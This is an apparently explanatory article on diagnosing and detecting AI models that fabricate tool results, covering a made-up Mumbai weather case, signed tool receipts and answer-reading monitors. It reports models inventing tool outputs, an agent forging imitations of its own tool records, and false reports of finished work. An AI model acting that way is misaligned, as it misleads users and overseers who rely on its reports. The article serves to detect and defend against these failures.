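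Some models read a real result and still do not act on it. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, gave six models a tool for reading sections of a cancer patient's chart. Turk changed whether the chart recorded surgery, then scored from 0 to 1 whether the models' treatment recommendations changed as they should. Five models scored between 0.025 and 0.203 higher with the tool than with the whole chart in the prompt. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050 even though it had read much the same sections as the others, so a missed stop or a missing call can't explain its result.

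A sensible model may reject a surprising result because it looks wrong, which weakens this test and any other that relies on surprising results. Medical annotators judged 29 of the 49 surgery cases they reviewed to be incoherent, and a change in one section could conflict with the rest of the chart. The best model using the tool scored only 0.273. A developer should therefore choose a value that is unexpected but possible, and check whether the answer mentions it as well as whether the model accepts it.

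### The Mumbai lookup from log to verdict

Suppose a user complains that the assistant reported 28°C and light rain in Mumbai on a dry afternoon. The application's log contains a call to get_weather, a reading of 28°C and an answer that agrees with it. (The case and its numbers are made up.)

The developer first retrieves the raw tokens. The model generated the call, the marker that opens a tool result, the reading and the answer in one output, with the only stop token at the end. A stop token right after the call would have suggested a problem with the server's list of stop tokens. The model produced none there, so the server had no stop token to detect at that point.

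Next, the developer searches the weather service's records and finds no request from the application that afternoon. This rules out a faulty service or a misreported result, so the model invented the reading.

The developer then makes the software stop generation at the end of the call and replays the conversation. The harness runs get_weather, the service returns 31°C, and the model's reply gives the same temperature. The failure was therefore an overrun, and stopping generation at the end of the call fixes it. The application already uses native function calling, so switching to it is not an option.

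It is still unclear why the model kept writing. Given the original conversation up to the end of the call, the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.30 and the tool-result marker 0.65. In a new session with the same question, it gives the stop token 0.98. The weights and the template are the same in both, so the cause must be in the conversation. Twenty minutes earlier, the model had invented a reading for Delhi, and the harness had saved it directly after the call. When the developer deletes that exchange, the probability of the stop token rises to 0.97.

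Finally, the developer has a test version of the tool return 19°C, which is unusually cool for Mumbai but possible. The model's answer gives 19°C and adds that this is low for the season, so the model is using the tool's result rather than inventing a likely temperature.

An earlier invented result, which the harness should have deleted, made this overrun likely. The harness needs to stop the model after each call and discard anything it writes past that point. Invented results also need to be removed from existing sessions. We can't tell why the model first overran, on the Delhi question, unless someone also saved the tokens from that overrun.

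### Execution receipts

Software can match claims to records automatically. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the harness create a signed receipt each time it runs a tool. The signature is

s = HMAC(k, id | tool | H(input) | H(output) | time)

where k is a secret key, H turns data into a short fingerprint, the bars join the fields together, and HMAC is a standard way to compute a code that only someone with the key can produce. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. It then writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt that supports it. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with facts that the harness extracted from the output.

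The programming agent described in TechNewsWorld learned to write convincing imitations of its own tool records, but it could not have produced a valid signature. Basu says that changing the number of results in a receipt invalidates the signature, but the published formula does not cover that number or the extracted facts. A checker would have to recompute them from the signed output.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 600 of them without errors. It detected 94.2 percent of fabricated tool calls, raised false alarms on 4 percent of the error-free scenarios, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and looking for differences caught only 38 percent of the fabricated calls.

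Real overruns could be harder to detect than the fabricated calls in Basu's test. Basu made each one by inserting a reference to a nonexistent call into an otherwise correct answer, which is the easiest kind of error for a lookup to find. A model that has overrun might instead give no receipt, or cite a genuine one from an earlier weather lookup. If there is no receipt, the checker marks the claim as unsupported, but it does the same to any ordinary statement from a model that didn't follow the tagging instructions, and 8 to 15 percent of responses lacked the tags, depending on the model. If the model cites the earlier receipt, that receipt is valid, so the checker has to detect that it records a different temperature.

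*Epistemic Guard* (2026) closes part of this gap by accepting only receipts from the current turn. A program outside the agent's process signs the receipts and distinguishes calls it rejected from calls that ran and failed. Before a reply reaches the user, the system checks any claim to have changed something, such as closing an issue or sending an email, against the receipts. This check would suit Claude Code's false reports of finished work better than an invented temperature, because stating a temperature isn't a claim to have changed anything. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also stores the source of each claim and replays the run, and its test tasks include empty results and tool errors.

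A missing receipt shows that no recorded tool run supports a claim, but it doesn't show why. The model may have kept generating instead of stopping for the tool, never written a call, or written one that the software dropped. The developer needs the raw tokens to tell these cases apart.

### Detectors that read the answer

Other detectors check the agent's text for suspicious features. Gurram built a rule-based monitor that makes the agent withhold its answer after a second tool error or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes about seven microseconds per run.

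Under text matching, it cut GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8 to 32.8 percent of tasks. Most of that drop would have come from withholding any answers at all, since withholding the same number at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1 percent.

The log-based validator did worse. It withheld answers on 186 of 475 scorable tasks. An ordinary run without the validator was wrong on 100 of those 186. Since the ordinary run was wrong on about 70 percent of all 475 tasks, choosing 186 at random should have caught about 130 wrong answers. Differences between the two runs may explain some of the shortfall, but there is no sign that the validator was good at picking out wrong answers. One reason for its poor performance is that its number rule was triggered by list numbering and parts of dates.

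The monitor also can't detect an overrun that leaves no tool output, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. It withheld fewer than 3 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, although that model invented results more often than any other proprietary model in the study. A simple additional rule would withhold any answer that reports a tool's result when the harness has no record of running a tool.

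Trained detectors can have a similar blind spot. For one part of the *ToolHACE* dataset, the researchers collected real model answers from 2,500 conversations, all of which already contained a genuine tool result. A detector trained on those answers can learn to spot a misreported temperature, but it sees no examples in which no tool ran.
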